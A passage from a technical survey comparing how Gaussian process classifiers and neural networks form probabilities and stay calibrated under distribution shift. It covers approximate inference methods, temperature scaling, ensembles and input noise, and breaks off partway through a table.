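The classifier does not simply convert m into a probability. It averages sigmoid(f) over the whole Gaussian distribution of the latent value. This average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid is close to a rescaled probit function, and the average of a probit function over a Gaussian does have one. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use this substitution to derive

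p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8)).

MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, describes the effect as a "moderation" of the classifier's output. For a latent mean of 3, the formula gives the following probabilities:

| Latent variance v | Divisor √(1 + πv/8) | Probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 2.13 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.62 |

The probability falls because the sigmoid flattens out near 1. When the variance is 9, about 16% of the plausible latent values are negative and give probabilities below 0.5. An equal share lies above 6, but those values don't offset the negative ones, because the probability at 3 is already 0.95 and can rise by less than 0.05.

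The divisor acts like a temperature. At a variance of 9, it nearly equals the temperature of 2.12 that softened the network in the earlier example, and it also lowers 0.95 to 0.80. But the GP classifier has a separate divisor for each input, so it can leave a familiar patient's probability near 0.95 and lower the probability for an unfamiliar patient with the same latent mean. As Kristiadi and colleagues point out, this averaging never moves a two-class prediction across 0.5, so the predicted class stays the same.

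### Far from the training data

With an RBF kernel, every entry of k* shrinks to zero as the new input moves away from the training data. The formulas above then give m = 0 and v = s², their values before training, so p returns to 0.5.

Suppose that all the training patients have the same input, that the posterior there has mean 3 and variance 1, and that the prior variance is 9. The prediction then changes with distance as follows:

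| Distance in lengthscales | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 6.1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 8.9 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 9.0 | 0.50 |

The lower mean and the higher variance both move the probability towards 0.5. At a distance of one lengthscale, the lower mean alone would give a probability of 0.86, and the higher variance reduces it to 0.73. Further out, the variance hardly matters because the mean is close to zero, and a mean of zero gives 0.5 at any variance.

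Far from the training data, two-class predictions return to 0.5, which is a poor default for a disease that affects one patient in twenty. Williams and Barber add a constant to the kernel, which represents an unknown offset shared by all inputs. Predictions far from the data then return to an overall level estimated from the labels. Without this constant, a model with several classes and identical zero-mean priors gives each class equal probability far from the data.

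A linear kernel, k(x, x′) = s² x·x′, behaves differently because it corresponds to functions f(x) = w·x with random weights w. Moving an input t times as far from the origin in the same direction multiplies its latent mean by t and its variance by t². For large t, the divisor also grows roughly in proportion to t, so the ratio of mean to divisor approaches a constant that is usually not zero.

For example, if the latent mean is 1 and the variance is 0.25 at distance 1, the probability is 0.72 there, 0.90 at distance 3 and 0.95 at distance 10, and it approaches 0.96 as the distance increases. The classifier's confidence rises with distance from the data, even though its latent variance grows without limit. If more training data reduced the variance at distance 1 to 0.025, the limiting probability would exceed 0.9999.

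Kristiadi and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for a Bayesian linear classifier that uses features from a fixed neural network. Far from the data, its confidence cannot exceed sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where μ is the mean of the weights and λ is their smallest variance in any direction. This improves on the same classifier with a single setting of its weights, whose confidence can approach 1, but it does not bring confidence back to 0.5. Caution far from the data therefore depends on the kernel, and other kernels, such as the NNGP kernel derived from infinitely wide networks, have to be checked separately.

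### A conditional guarantee of calibration

The theoretical case for GP classifiers under distribution shift is stronger than the observation that they become cautious. It rests on three premises:

- Correct prior: the true latent function is a random draw from the model's prior, so the kernel and its settings are right.
- Correct likelihood: at every input x, in training and in use, the label is a random draw with probability sigmoid(f(x)).
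- Exact inference: the classifier computes the posterior and the average over it without error.

Under these premises, the classifier's output p̂ is the actual conditional probability of the event, P(Y = 1 | training data, x*). Now collect all the cases, across many draws of the latent function and the training data, in which p̂ = 0.8. The event has a probability of 0.8 in each of them, so it happens in 80% of them overall. In symbols,

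P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = E[P(Y = 1 | training data, x*) | p̂ = p] = p,

which is the definition of calibration.

This argument does not require the test inputs to resemble the training inputs. They can come from another hospital or from a region with no training data, as long as nobody selects them using information the model lacks about the latent function or the labels. The guarantee therefore holds under a pure covariate shift. A network trained to a single setting of its weights has no such guarantee, but a Bayesian neural network would have one under the same premises. The argument is thus a reason to prefer Bayesian averaging in general, and Gaussian processes only where their priors are more realistic or their posteriors easier to compute.

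The guarantee also holds only on average over the prior, while a real application has one true function. Suppose that all the patients at a new hospital lie close together but far from the training data. An RBF classifier gives each of them a probability of about 0.5. With an output scale of 3, half of the functions in the prior have a true disease rate above 0.88 or below 0.12 at such a point. If the true rate among these patients is 0.9, the calibration error at this hospital is 0.4, even though every premise of the guarantee holds. Across many hospitals with independent latent functions, the high and low rates would balance. Data from one hospital cannot show this balance, because the function is smooth and neighbouring patients therefore have similar errors.

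The guarantee assumes a correct prior, and that assumption fails when the kernel is wrong. In the example with all training patients at one input, suppose the assumed lengthscale is twice the true one. At a distance where the right model would give a probability of 0.55, this classifier gives 0.73. The same mistake would matter less among dense training data, where the labels largely determine the latent function. A wrong kernel is therefore most harmful under the kind of shift the guarantee is supposed to cover. Fitting the lengthscale by marginal likelihood reduces the risk, but the training data contain little information about how the function behaves elsewhere.

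The premise that the likelihood is correct fails when labels depend on a clean input that the model is not given. In the earlier clinic example with the noisy instrument, a GP classifier trained on many exact measurements would give about 0.94 for a reading of 2, although the true rate is about 0.76. The reading lies within the range of the training data, so the posterior variance is small and averaging over the posterior barely changes the probability. If the training readings have the same noise, the classifier can learn the true rates, although a kernel chosen for clean inputs may fit those rates badly.

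Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, all earlier multi-class GP classifiers assumed noise-free inputs. They built versions that model the noise and compared them with a standard GP classifier on synthetic, benchmark and astronomical data. The noise-modelling versions had similar classification error but better log-likelihood on test data. This is consistent with ignoring input noise harming the predicted probabilities more than it harms the choice of class.

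### Approximating the posterior

Inference is approximate in almost every application, and the direction of the resulting error depends on the method. Laplace's approximation, which Williams and Barber used, finds the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian that matches the curvature there. The posterior is skewed, so its peak is a poor guide to where most of its probability lies.

Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, illustrate the problem with one training case, a positive label, and a probit likelihood. The prior for the latent value has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The label makes most negative values improbable, but the posterior's peak stays fairly close to zero while much of the probability lies at larger positive values. Laplace's approximation centres a Gaussian on the peak, so it puts too much weight on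 negative values. Working through the example gives an exact probability of 0.91 that a second case with the same input has a positive label, whereas Laplace's approximation gives 0.77.

The gap between the peak and the bulk of the distribution widens as the number of training cases grows, because most of the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell away from its centre. Kuss and Rasmussen therefore expected Laplace's approximation to be too cautious. They confirmed this by comparing the approximation with long sampling runs on distinguishing handwritten threes from fives. For one training digit, Laplace's approximation assigned the wrong class a probability of about 18%, while a more accurate method assigned it less than 0.1%.

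That method was expectation propagation (EP), which replaces each S-shaped factor in the likelihood with a Gaussian one. For each training case in turn, EP swaps the true factor back in, calculates the resulting mean and variance of the latent value, and adjusts the Gaussian factor to reproduce them. It repeats this until the factors stop changing. In the one-patient example, EP gives 0.88, much closer to the exact 0.91. On the digits, its probabilities agreed very well with those from sampling.

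Variational methods choose the Gaussian q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the true posterior P:

KL(q ‖ P) = ∫ q(f) ln(q(f) / P(f)) df.

The divergence is an average over q, so the two kinds of mismatch affect it very differently. A region where q gives probability 0.1 and the posterior gives 0.001 adds about 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the divergence. If the two probabilities are swapped, the region contributes about −0.005. The best q therefore puts little probability where the posterior is very small, even if it also misses places where the posterior is substantial. For a skewed posterior, this makes q too narrow and moves its mean away from zero. The numerator in the averaging formula is then too large and the divisor too small, which makes the classifier overconfident.

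Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared these methods with sampling and with an older variational method that also places a separate lower bound on each label's factor. They found the following biases where the posterior was far from Gaussian:

| Method | Error in the probabilities | Running time (Laplace = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Strongly underconfident | 1 |
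| Expectation propagation | Close to sampling | 10 |
| KL minimisation | Slightly overconfident | 150 |
| Separate variational bounds | Overconfident, more so than KL minimisation | 8 |
| Sampling | None in the limit of long runs | Over 500 |

These differences barely affect accuracy, because all the Gaussian approximations usually get the sign of the latent mean right. With one setting of the kernel, Laplace's approximation misclassified only 16 of 773 test digits, but its probabilities carried just 0.25 bits of information about each label. This measure is a rescaled NLL, on which random guessing scores 0 and perfect, confident prediction scores 1. Nickisch and Rasmussen also ran 96 trials with six datasets, eight kernels and two likelihoods, and took each method's best score in each trial. Laplace's approximation fell below the average of the seven methods compared in 31 trials, while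 EP and KL minimisation never did.

The size of the problem varies with the data. In Kuss and Rasmussen's benchmarks, Laplace's approximation and EP both had an error rate of 2% when predicting the sex of crabs, but Laplace's information score was 0.68 bits and EP's was 0.91. On the two medical datasets the scores were almost identical, at 0.252 and 0.253 for diabetes and 0.804 and 0.805 for breast cancer. Nickisch and Rasmussen explain that very noisy labels lead to a small output scale and a nearly Gaussian posterior, on which all the methods agree. This would fit the diabetes data, where both methods misclassified about 23% of patients.

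SVGP, the usual choice for large datasets, combines KL minimisation with a summary of the latent function by its values at M inducing points, whose positions can be adjusted during training. It fits a Gaussian posterior over those values. This reduces the computation from order N³ to about NM², a factor of about 260,000 with the 262,144 images and 512 inducing points used by Zheng and colleagues. Neither of the two older comparisons tested SVGP, so its bias is less well established than that of Laplace's approximation. SVGP minimises the same kind of divergence as the KL method, which is a reason to expect some overconfidence, but the inducing points introduce other errors.

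SVGP also chooses the kernel's settings by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood. Nickisch and Rasmussen found that such a bound could be higher for settings that gave worse predictions, and they considered it problematic for choosing settings. An SVGP classifier's prior can therefore be wrong partly because its inference is approximate.

Sampling avoids the Gaussian assumption. HMC samples latent values, using the slope of the posterior to find probable regions, and the classifier averages the probabilities over these samples. Zheng and colleagues made this possible for about 300,000 images by replacing the kernel matrix with a product of much smaller matrices, so their samples come from the posterior of a simplified model. They report much better calibration than with SVGP on images from an unfamiliar hospital.

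Their tuning experiments suggest that a more exact approximation is not always better calibrated. On a subset of 50,000 images, they varied the rank of the simplified matrix from 100 to 500. A higher rank reproduces the kernel more closely, but ECE rose steadily with rank, and overall performance was best at 200. This may be because the kernel itself was wrong, since they fixed its output scale at 1 and tuned only the lengthscale. If so, approximating the model's posterior more closely would not necessarily improve the probabilities.

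These biases also affect comparisons with neural networks. A GP classifier that uses Laplace's approximation may be underconfident on clean data, and may then appear robust when noise lowers its accuracy. One that uses SVGP may do worse than the same model would with exact inference.

### Treating classes as regression targets

Another way to avoid the non-Gaussian posterior is to treat the labels 0 and 1 as real numbers and fit an ordinary GP regression. The posterior is then Gaussian, so the classifier needs no iterative refinement. With unlimited data, the function that minimises the squared error converges to the true class probabilities.

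With limited data, the approach can predict values below 0 or above 1, and it wrongly assumes the same noise everywhere. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so it changes with the outcome's probability p. Once the kernel and noise level are fixed, the posterior variance depends only on where the training inputs lie, not on their labels. A region where ill and healthy patients mix therefore gets the same variance as an equally dense region where everyone is ill. Nickisch and Rasmussen tested a version that converts the regression output into valid probabilities, and it scored below the average of the seven methods in 92 of their 96 trials.

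*Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification* (Milios, Camoriano and colleagues, 2018) keeps the speed of regression but changes the targets. It represents each training label by a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The distribution's parameter is 1 + ε for the observed class and ε for every other class, for a small positive ε.

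One can draw from a Dirichlet distribution by drawing an independent gamma variable for each class and dividing by their sum. The method approximates each gamma variable by a lognormal one with the same mean and variance, so that its logarithm is Gaussian. For a class with parameter α, the regression target and its noise variance are

target = ln α − (noise variance)/2, noise variance = ln(1 + 1/α).

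With ε = 0.01, the observed class gets a target of −0.33 with noise variance 0.69, and every other class gets a target of −6.9 with noise variance 4.6. The model fits one GP regression per class to these targets, draws samples from the posteriors, and averages their softmax probabilities. The label transformation is done before training and needs no iteration. Milios and colleagues choose the ε that gives the lowest NLL on the training data. The usual marginal likelihood is unsuitable because it favours values that bring the targets of different classes too close together.

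Tests of the Dirichlet method used an RBF kernel and nine datasets with between about 11,000 and 4 million training cases. Both the Dirichlet method and a variational GP classifier were well calibrated. Plain regression on the labels gave distorted, S-shaped reliability curves. Platt scaling, which passes the output through a sigmoid, removed most of this distortion, but fitting the sigmoid's two parameters required holding out a fifth of the training data. The Dirichlet method needed no such correction. The training and test cases came from random splits of the same data, so these results do not establish calibration under distribution shift.

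The Dirichlet method's accuracy tended to fall between that of plain regression and that of the variational classifier, but it trained orders of magnitude faster than the variational classifier. Some of the time saved can be used for more inducing points. On three of the datasets, adding them brought the Dirichlet method's error rate below that of the variational classifier with fewer points, and training still took a fraction of the time.

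## How neural networks form their probabilities, and why shifted inputs make them overconfident

A standard neural network's confidence depends only on how far apart its final-layer scores are, and training tends to push those scores apart. The network has no posterior variance that could lower its confidence on an unfamiliar input.

### Logits, softmax and cross-entropy

For a problem with K classes, the final layer produces K real numbers z_1, …, z_K, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p_1, …, p_K, as it does with the latent values of a multi-class GP classifier.

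The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the class with the larger logit a probability of 0.88, a difference of 4 gives 0.98, and a difference of 8 gives 0.9997.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the NLL of the training labels. For one example with true class y, the loss is −ln p_y. Its slope with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the true class and p_k for every other class. Finite logits cannot make p_y exactly 1, so each training step pushes the true class's logit up and the other logits down.

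Errors on the training data limit this process. Suppose a two-class network gives the right class a lead of 2 on nine training examples out of ten, and gives the wrong class a lead of 2 on the tenth. The average loss is 0.33. Doubling the final layer's weights doubles every lead and raises the average loss to 0.42, because the loss on the one error rises by more than the total loss on the nine correct answers falls. The loss is lowest at a lead of 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9, equal to the accuracy.

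If the network classifies all ten examples correctly, larger leads always lower the loss, so no finite lead is best. Doubling the leads lowers the loss from 0.13 to 0.02, and doubling them again lowers it to 0.0003. A large network can classify all its training data correctly and still get one new case in ten wrong. Further training then raises its confidence on new cases too, while its accuracy on them hardly changes.

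Guo and colleagues give this explanation for the overconfidence of newer networks. In one of their training runs on CIFAR-100, the NLL on test images got worse late in training while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became better at choosing classes but worse at giving probabilities. ECE also rose with the depth and width of the network, and with weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Strengthening weight decay well past the setting with the best accuracy kept improving calibration. They do not claim to have shown causation, but the effect of weight decay fits the explanation because weight decay limits the size of the logits.

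*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a convolutional image network, a vision transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. In all three, ECE on validation data reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, ECE was lowest after 60 of 200 passes through the training data.

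### Almost certain far from the data

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and return that sum, or zero if it is negative. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as the input moves away from the origin in almost any direction.

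The proof relies on each unit being either on or off at a given input. The pattern of on and off units divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region the network reduces to a linear formula. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the path αx cannot return to a region after leaving it, because the regions are convex. The path therefore eventually stays in one region, where each logit has the form a_k + αb_k. The lead of the class with the largest slope b_k then grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have the same weights in that region.

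If the lead equals α, for example, confidence is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. Temperature scaling only delays the increase. With T = 2, the same confidence levels occur at twice the distance. A GP classifier with an RBF kernel instead falls back to its prior confidence as the distance grows.

Laboratory values have no fixed upper limit, so the theorem can matter for medical tables. A glucose value recorded in mg/dL instead of mmol/L is 18 times too large. The proof also works when only one feature grows, as long as the logits in the last region change at different rates as that feature grows. Whether a factor of 18 is enough to cause extreme confidence depends on the network.

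### What the theorem leaves open for images

Pixel values have a fixed range, so noise or blur can move an image only a limited distance from the training data. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, and they separately tested what happens within that range.

The researchers multiplied uniformly random images by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting inputs were not valid images. After the researchers clipped the pixel values to the valid range, about 99% or more of the inputs still received a confidence above 95%. But multiplying by 8 and clipping sets about seven eighths of the pixels to their maximum, so the result looks more like an overexposed photograph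 than a grainy one.

Confidence on other unfamiliar images was high but less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.83 on smoothed random noise and 0.80 on house numbers. When the researchers searched near each noise image for the version with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 of its range, mean confidence rose to 1.00. Regions of extreme confidence therefore exist inside the pixel range, although random noise does not usually fall in them.

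Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give every class the same probability on noise images, including the slightly altered versions they could find that made the network most confident. For CIFAR-10, this lowered confidence to 0.10 on noise, the minimum with ten classes, and to 0.26 on house numbers. Confidence stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, so the effect evidently did not extend to inputs that resemble the training data.

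Mildly corrupted images still resemble the training data, so the network's overconfidence on them needs another explanation. A likely one is that corruption removes the details that separate similar classes, while the remaining features give one class a much higher score than the others. A blurred dog may then have the features of a clear cat, and the network labels it a cat as confidently as it would a clear cat.

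### A Gaussian posterior on the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues keep the trained network but use Laplace's approximation to replace the single setting of its last-layer weights with a Gaussian distribution. Far from the data, confidence then levels off below 1, as it does with a linear kernel. Using a Gaussian distribution over all the weights gives a similar limit on confidence, so treating only the last layer as Bayesian is enough for the guarantee. The proof covers two-class problems and relies on the probit approximation.

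To test the result, Kristiadi and colleagues built two-class problems from pairs of easily confused classes. They measured mean confidence on ordinary test images and on noise images multiplied by 100:

| Source of the two classes | Ordinary network: test / noise | Temperature scaling: test / noise | Last-layer Gaussian: test / noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.9% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 79.4% / 67.5% |
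| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 98.9% | 90.5% / 97.6% | 76.4% / 50.6% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.4% / 98.8% | 98.2% / 95.9% | 80.7% / 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% / 100.0% | 74.5% / 100.0% | 66.7% / 53.5% |

The last-layer Gaussian brings confidence on distant noise close to 50%, while temperature scaling barely changes it. But the Gaussian also lowers confidence on ordinary test images without changing the predicted classes. Temperature scaling fits confidence to held-out data, so its values in the test column roughly indicate accuracy. Judged against those values, the Gaussian is underconfident on test images by 8 to 21 percentage points.

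This underconfidence comes partly from how the researchers chose the width of the prior on the weights. A wider prior lowers confidence everywhere, and they chose the width using a score that rewarded both good probabilities on familiar images and uncertainty on random noise.

With ten or more classes, the proof no longer applies, and the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer Gaussian reduced the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but the MNIST network's stayed at 99.9%. A Gaussian over all layers reduced the MNIST network's to 55.6%. On real pictures of house numbers, which are less distant from the training data than the noise, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence was 62.5%. The last-layer Gaussian lowered it to 45.9%, and temperature scaling, which uses a single temperature, achieved about half that reduction, lowering it to 54.6%.

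The limit on confidence can also be too high to be useful. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the problem to the network's finite number of ReLU features. When an input is scaled by α, the variance of the logit grows only like α², the same rate as the square of its mean. They add a Gaussian process that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features. Its variance grows like α³, so the class probabilities become equal in the limit far from the training data. Near the training data the added variance is negligible, so the original predictions barely change, and the added process by itself makes little difference under mild corruption.

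### Four procedures for better probabilities

Temperature scaling normally uses the T that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled cases. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A variant with a separate factor for each class learned nearly the same factor for all of them, so a single factor was enough to remove most of the miscalibration. These results are for test data from the same source as the held-out cases.

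Many networks are trained with dropout, which sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step to prevent overfitting, and then switch it off for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network many times with different units set to zero, and averages the softmax probabilities. One can interpret these random versions of the network as draws from an approximate posterior.

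Variational networks learn a distribution for every weight, usually an independent Gaussian with its own mean and spread. Training minimises the KL divergence from this distribution to the posterior, as in the variational methods for GP classifiers. To make a prediction, one draws several complete sets of weights, runs the network with each and averages the probabilities. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this approach doubles the number of values to learn and adds substantial computation to both training and prediction. They also note that long sampling runs have shown that such approximations, which need less computation, differ substantially from the true posterior.

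A deep ensemble needs no new training method, because each member is an ordinary network trained on the full training data. Suppose five two-class networks each have a confidence of 0.95. If all five predict the same class, the average probability for that class is also 0.95. If three predict one class and two predict the other, the average probability for the majority class is 0.59. The ensemble becomes less confident where its members disagree, but it cannot correct a confident error that they all share. Five members also need five times the computation and storage of one.

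### The 2019 comparison under distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues compared these procedures on six datasets. They rotated images of handwritten digits or moved them sideways. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, they used 20-layer and 50-layer networks, respectively, and applied the 80 distortions described earlier. They also tested newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA, and advertising records in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

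The following table gives ECE for the median distorted test set and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the distorted test sets exceeded:

| Method | CIFAR-10: median / upper quartile | ImageNet: median / upper quartile | Advertising: median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
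| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble (10 networks) | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Variational, all layers | 0.064 / 0.187 | – | 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was nearly as good as the ensemble for the median distortion, but its ECE at the upper quartile was much higher. The ensemble's main advantage was therefore under severe shift, where it was also the most accurate method. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under moderate and severe shift, so the ensemble's total size does not explain its lead. Adding members helped up to 50, the largest number tested, but five gave most of the benefit.

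The advertising data are the closest of the six datasets to a medical table, and there the ensemble lost its lead in ECE. It did about as well as the ordinary network on ECE, although its Brier score was better. Dropout had the lowest ECE. Temperature scaling worsened both ECE and the Brier score. Results on images are therefore weak evidence about which method to use for tabular data.

On the digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It also had the lowest confidence overall, which may explain part of this success. Ovadia and colleagues note that it was right more often than the other methods when its confidence was high. Lowering a network's confidence on all inputs could have the same effect, because fewer and safer predictions would then exceed any given threshold. Testing whether low overall confidence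 explains the result would require a comparison with a network whose confidence had been lowered to give the same signed gap on clean digits. The researchers could not get variational inference to work well on ImageNet or the newsgroup posts, and it performed poorly on the advertising data.

The newsgroup and DNA tests used inputs from classes that were absent from training. Most methods were more uncertain about posts on new topics than about posts on familiar ones, and the ensemble was consistently the most uncertain about the new topics. For the DNA test, the researchers trained on 10 classes of bacteria and added 60 unfamiliar classes to the test data. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9 were correct.

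The main comparison leaves out GP classifiers, which were hard to train at this scale. A GP head tested on CIFAR-10 did no better than the other last-layer methods.

The weak results of last-layer methods seem to conflict with the guarantee of Kristiadi and colleagues. One difference is that Ovadia and colleagues used variational inference and dropout on the last layer, not Laplace's approximation. The type of shift probably matters too. The guarantee concerns inputs whose features are far larger than any in training. A distorted photograph can have features of ordinary size that resemble those of the wrong class, and a posterior over the last layer is then unlikely to add much uncertainty. Each member of a deep ensemble learns its own features, so the members' predictions for such an image can differ.

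### Why a good temperature becomes a bad one

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, gives a formula for the failure of temperature scaling. It concerns graph neural networks, which classify an item partly by the features of the items linked to it. Let t be the size of the logit in a two-class network that is calibrated on familiar data. After a shift, in a simplified linear model, the following holds:

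confidence = sigmoid(t), accuracy = sigmoid(κt).

The value of κ depends on how informative the features and links still are, and it is 1 on familiar data. If a shift lowers it to 0.5, predictions with t = 3 keep a confidence of 0.95, but only 82% of them are correct. Dividing the logits by a further temperature of 1/κ = 2 would restore calibration. The earlier temperature cannot do this because it was fitted at the old value of κ.

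On five real graph datasets, choosing one new temperature using labels from the shifted data restored calibration in every case. Without labels, one has to estimate accuracy on the new data from the predictions alone. Bahi's method for this halved the calibration gap on synthetic shifts but was unreliable on the real graphs. The main obstacle was therefore not knowing the accuracy after the shift. Even with labels, a single temperature is the best correction only if the shift affects all cases in the same way, which would not be true in a hospital where only some instruments are noisier.

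Shift can also raise κ above 1 and make a network underconfident. Graph networks are often underconfident even on familiar data, so overconfidence is common in neural networks but not universal.

### Newer architectures and pretrained models

The networks in the 2017 and 2019 studies are old by current standards. In 2021, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 image models from 16 families. Two of the newer designs do not rely on convolution, which slides small filters across the image. Vision transformers split the image into patches and can combine information from any of them, while MLP-Mixer combines patches with fully connected layers. As corruption increased, the calibration of both designs deteriorated more slowly than that of the other families. This was still true after temperature scaling on clean images, so lower confidence on all inputs does not explain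 the difference.

Larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on clean images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated under strong corruption. More pretraining data raised accuracy without a consistent effect on calibration. For one convolutional model, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with either 1.3 million or 300 million pretraining images. The researchers conclude that architecture matters more for calibration than model size or the amount of pretraining.

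They also found that the model families best calibrated on clean images were usually the best calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues had found no such link, but they compared ways of correcting or averaging one architecture, while the 2021 study compared different architectures. A temperature fitted to clean images can give a low ECE on those images without making the features more robust. A better architecture may improve both the ECE and the robustness of the features.

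The evidence on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, is less consistent. CLIP can classify images using only the names of the classes, without training on labelled examples. The 2021 study found it well calibrated for its accuracy on ImageNet. But according to *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), a 2023 study by Will LeVine and colleagues found it miscalibrated when used without such training.

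These results raise the standard for GP classifiers. Outperforming a single convolutional network from 2017 would be weak evidence that a GP classifier can outperform an ensemble of newer pretrained networks, the kind of model that Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 to be best calibrated under realistic shifts.

In October 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a training method that uses the better calibration of networks early in training. They save the network at the point where its validation ECE is lowest, then train with two penalties added to the cross-entropy loss. These penalise departures from the saved network's predictions and from probabilities based on how close each example's early features are to the typical features of each class. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the method reduced ECE from 9.2% to 1.3%. It also had a lower ECE than most of the alternatives at every level of corruption.

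For a language model under shift, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and tested it on other question sets. The largest shift was to questions about common sense:

| Training method | Easy science: accuracy / ECE | Common sense: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.8% / 6.5% | 72.1% / 25.4% |
| Early-network penalties | 92.7% / 1.7% | 73.1% / 12.5% |

If the models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, mean confidence under ordinary fine-tuning fell from 99% to 97% between the two question sets, while accuracy fell by 21 percentage points. With the penalties, mean confidence fell from 94% to 86% and accuracy fell by 20 points. Confidence therefore responded more to the shift with the penalties, but the model was still overconfident by about 12 points. The main comparison does not include temperature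 scaling, so some of the improvement may come from lower confidence on all questions.

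## What noise in the inputs does to each model

Noise spread over many features moves a GP classifier's probabilities towards 0.5, even if the class remains easy to recognise. A standard neural network lacks this effect, so noise tends to leave it overconfident. Which model is better calibrated depends on how much the noise reduces accuracy.

### How noise shrinks the latent mean

Suppose a GP classifier with an RBF kernel has learned from clean inputs and then receives noisy ones. Its latent mean at an input x is a weighted sum of kernel values over the training inputs x_i:

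m(x) = Σ c_i k(x, x_i).

The weights c_i stay the same after training, so noise in x affects the mean only through the kernel values.

Let σ be the standard deviation of independent Gaussian noise in each of d features, and let ℓ be the lengthscale. The RBF kernel is a product with one factor per feature, so we can average over the noise one feature at a time. If the clean test input and a training input differ by u in some feature, the average factor is

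E[exp(−(u + ε)² / (2ℓ²))] = (1 + σ²/ℓ²)^(−1/2) exp(−u² / (2(ℓ² + σ²))).

Multiplying the d factors, with r for the distance between the two clean inputs and s for the output scale, gives

E[k] = s² (1 + σ²/ℓ²)^(−d/2) exp(−r² / (2(ℓ² + σ²))).

*Bayesian optimisation under uncertain inputs* (2019) gives a more general formula, in which both inputs can be noisy and each feature has its own lengthscale. *Safe Policy Search with Gaussian Process Models* (2017) uses a weighted sum of the same kind to predict from an uncertain input in a control problem.

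When σ is much smaller than ℓ, the exponential hardly changes, but the factor in front of it can still be small because its exponent grows with the number of features. For a digit image with 784 pixels and a lengthscale of 10, this factor is about 0.38 at σ = 0.5, which reduces a latent mean of 4 to about 1.5. At σ = 1, the factor is about 0.02 and the same mean falls to about 0.08.

Small errors in each pixel matter because they add up across the image. Noise with σ = 1 in each of the 784 pixels moves the image by about √784 = 28, or 2.8 lengthscales. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the line towards any particular training image, so the noisy image ends up further from all of them. Its kernel values with the training images therefore fall, much as they would for an image far from the training data. The total length of the noise varies little between images,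 so for most noisy images these values shrink by close to the average factor.

The latent variance rises at the same time. The reduction in variance due to the training data involves products of two kernel values, so it shrinks by the square of the factor. With a prior variance of 9 and a latent variance of 1 at the clean image, the averaging formula for two classes gives these values:

| Noise σ | Kernel factor | Latent mean | Latent variance | Probability |
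|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 3.13 | 4.1 | 0.87 |
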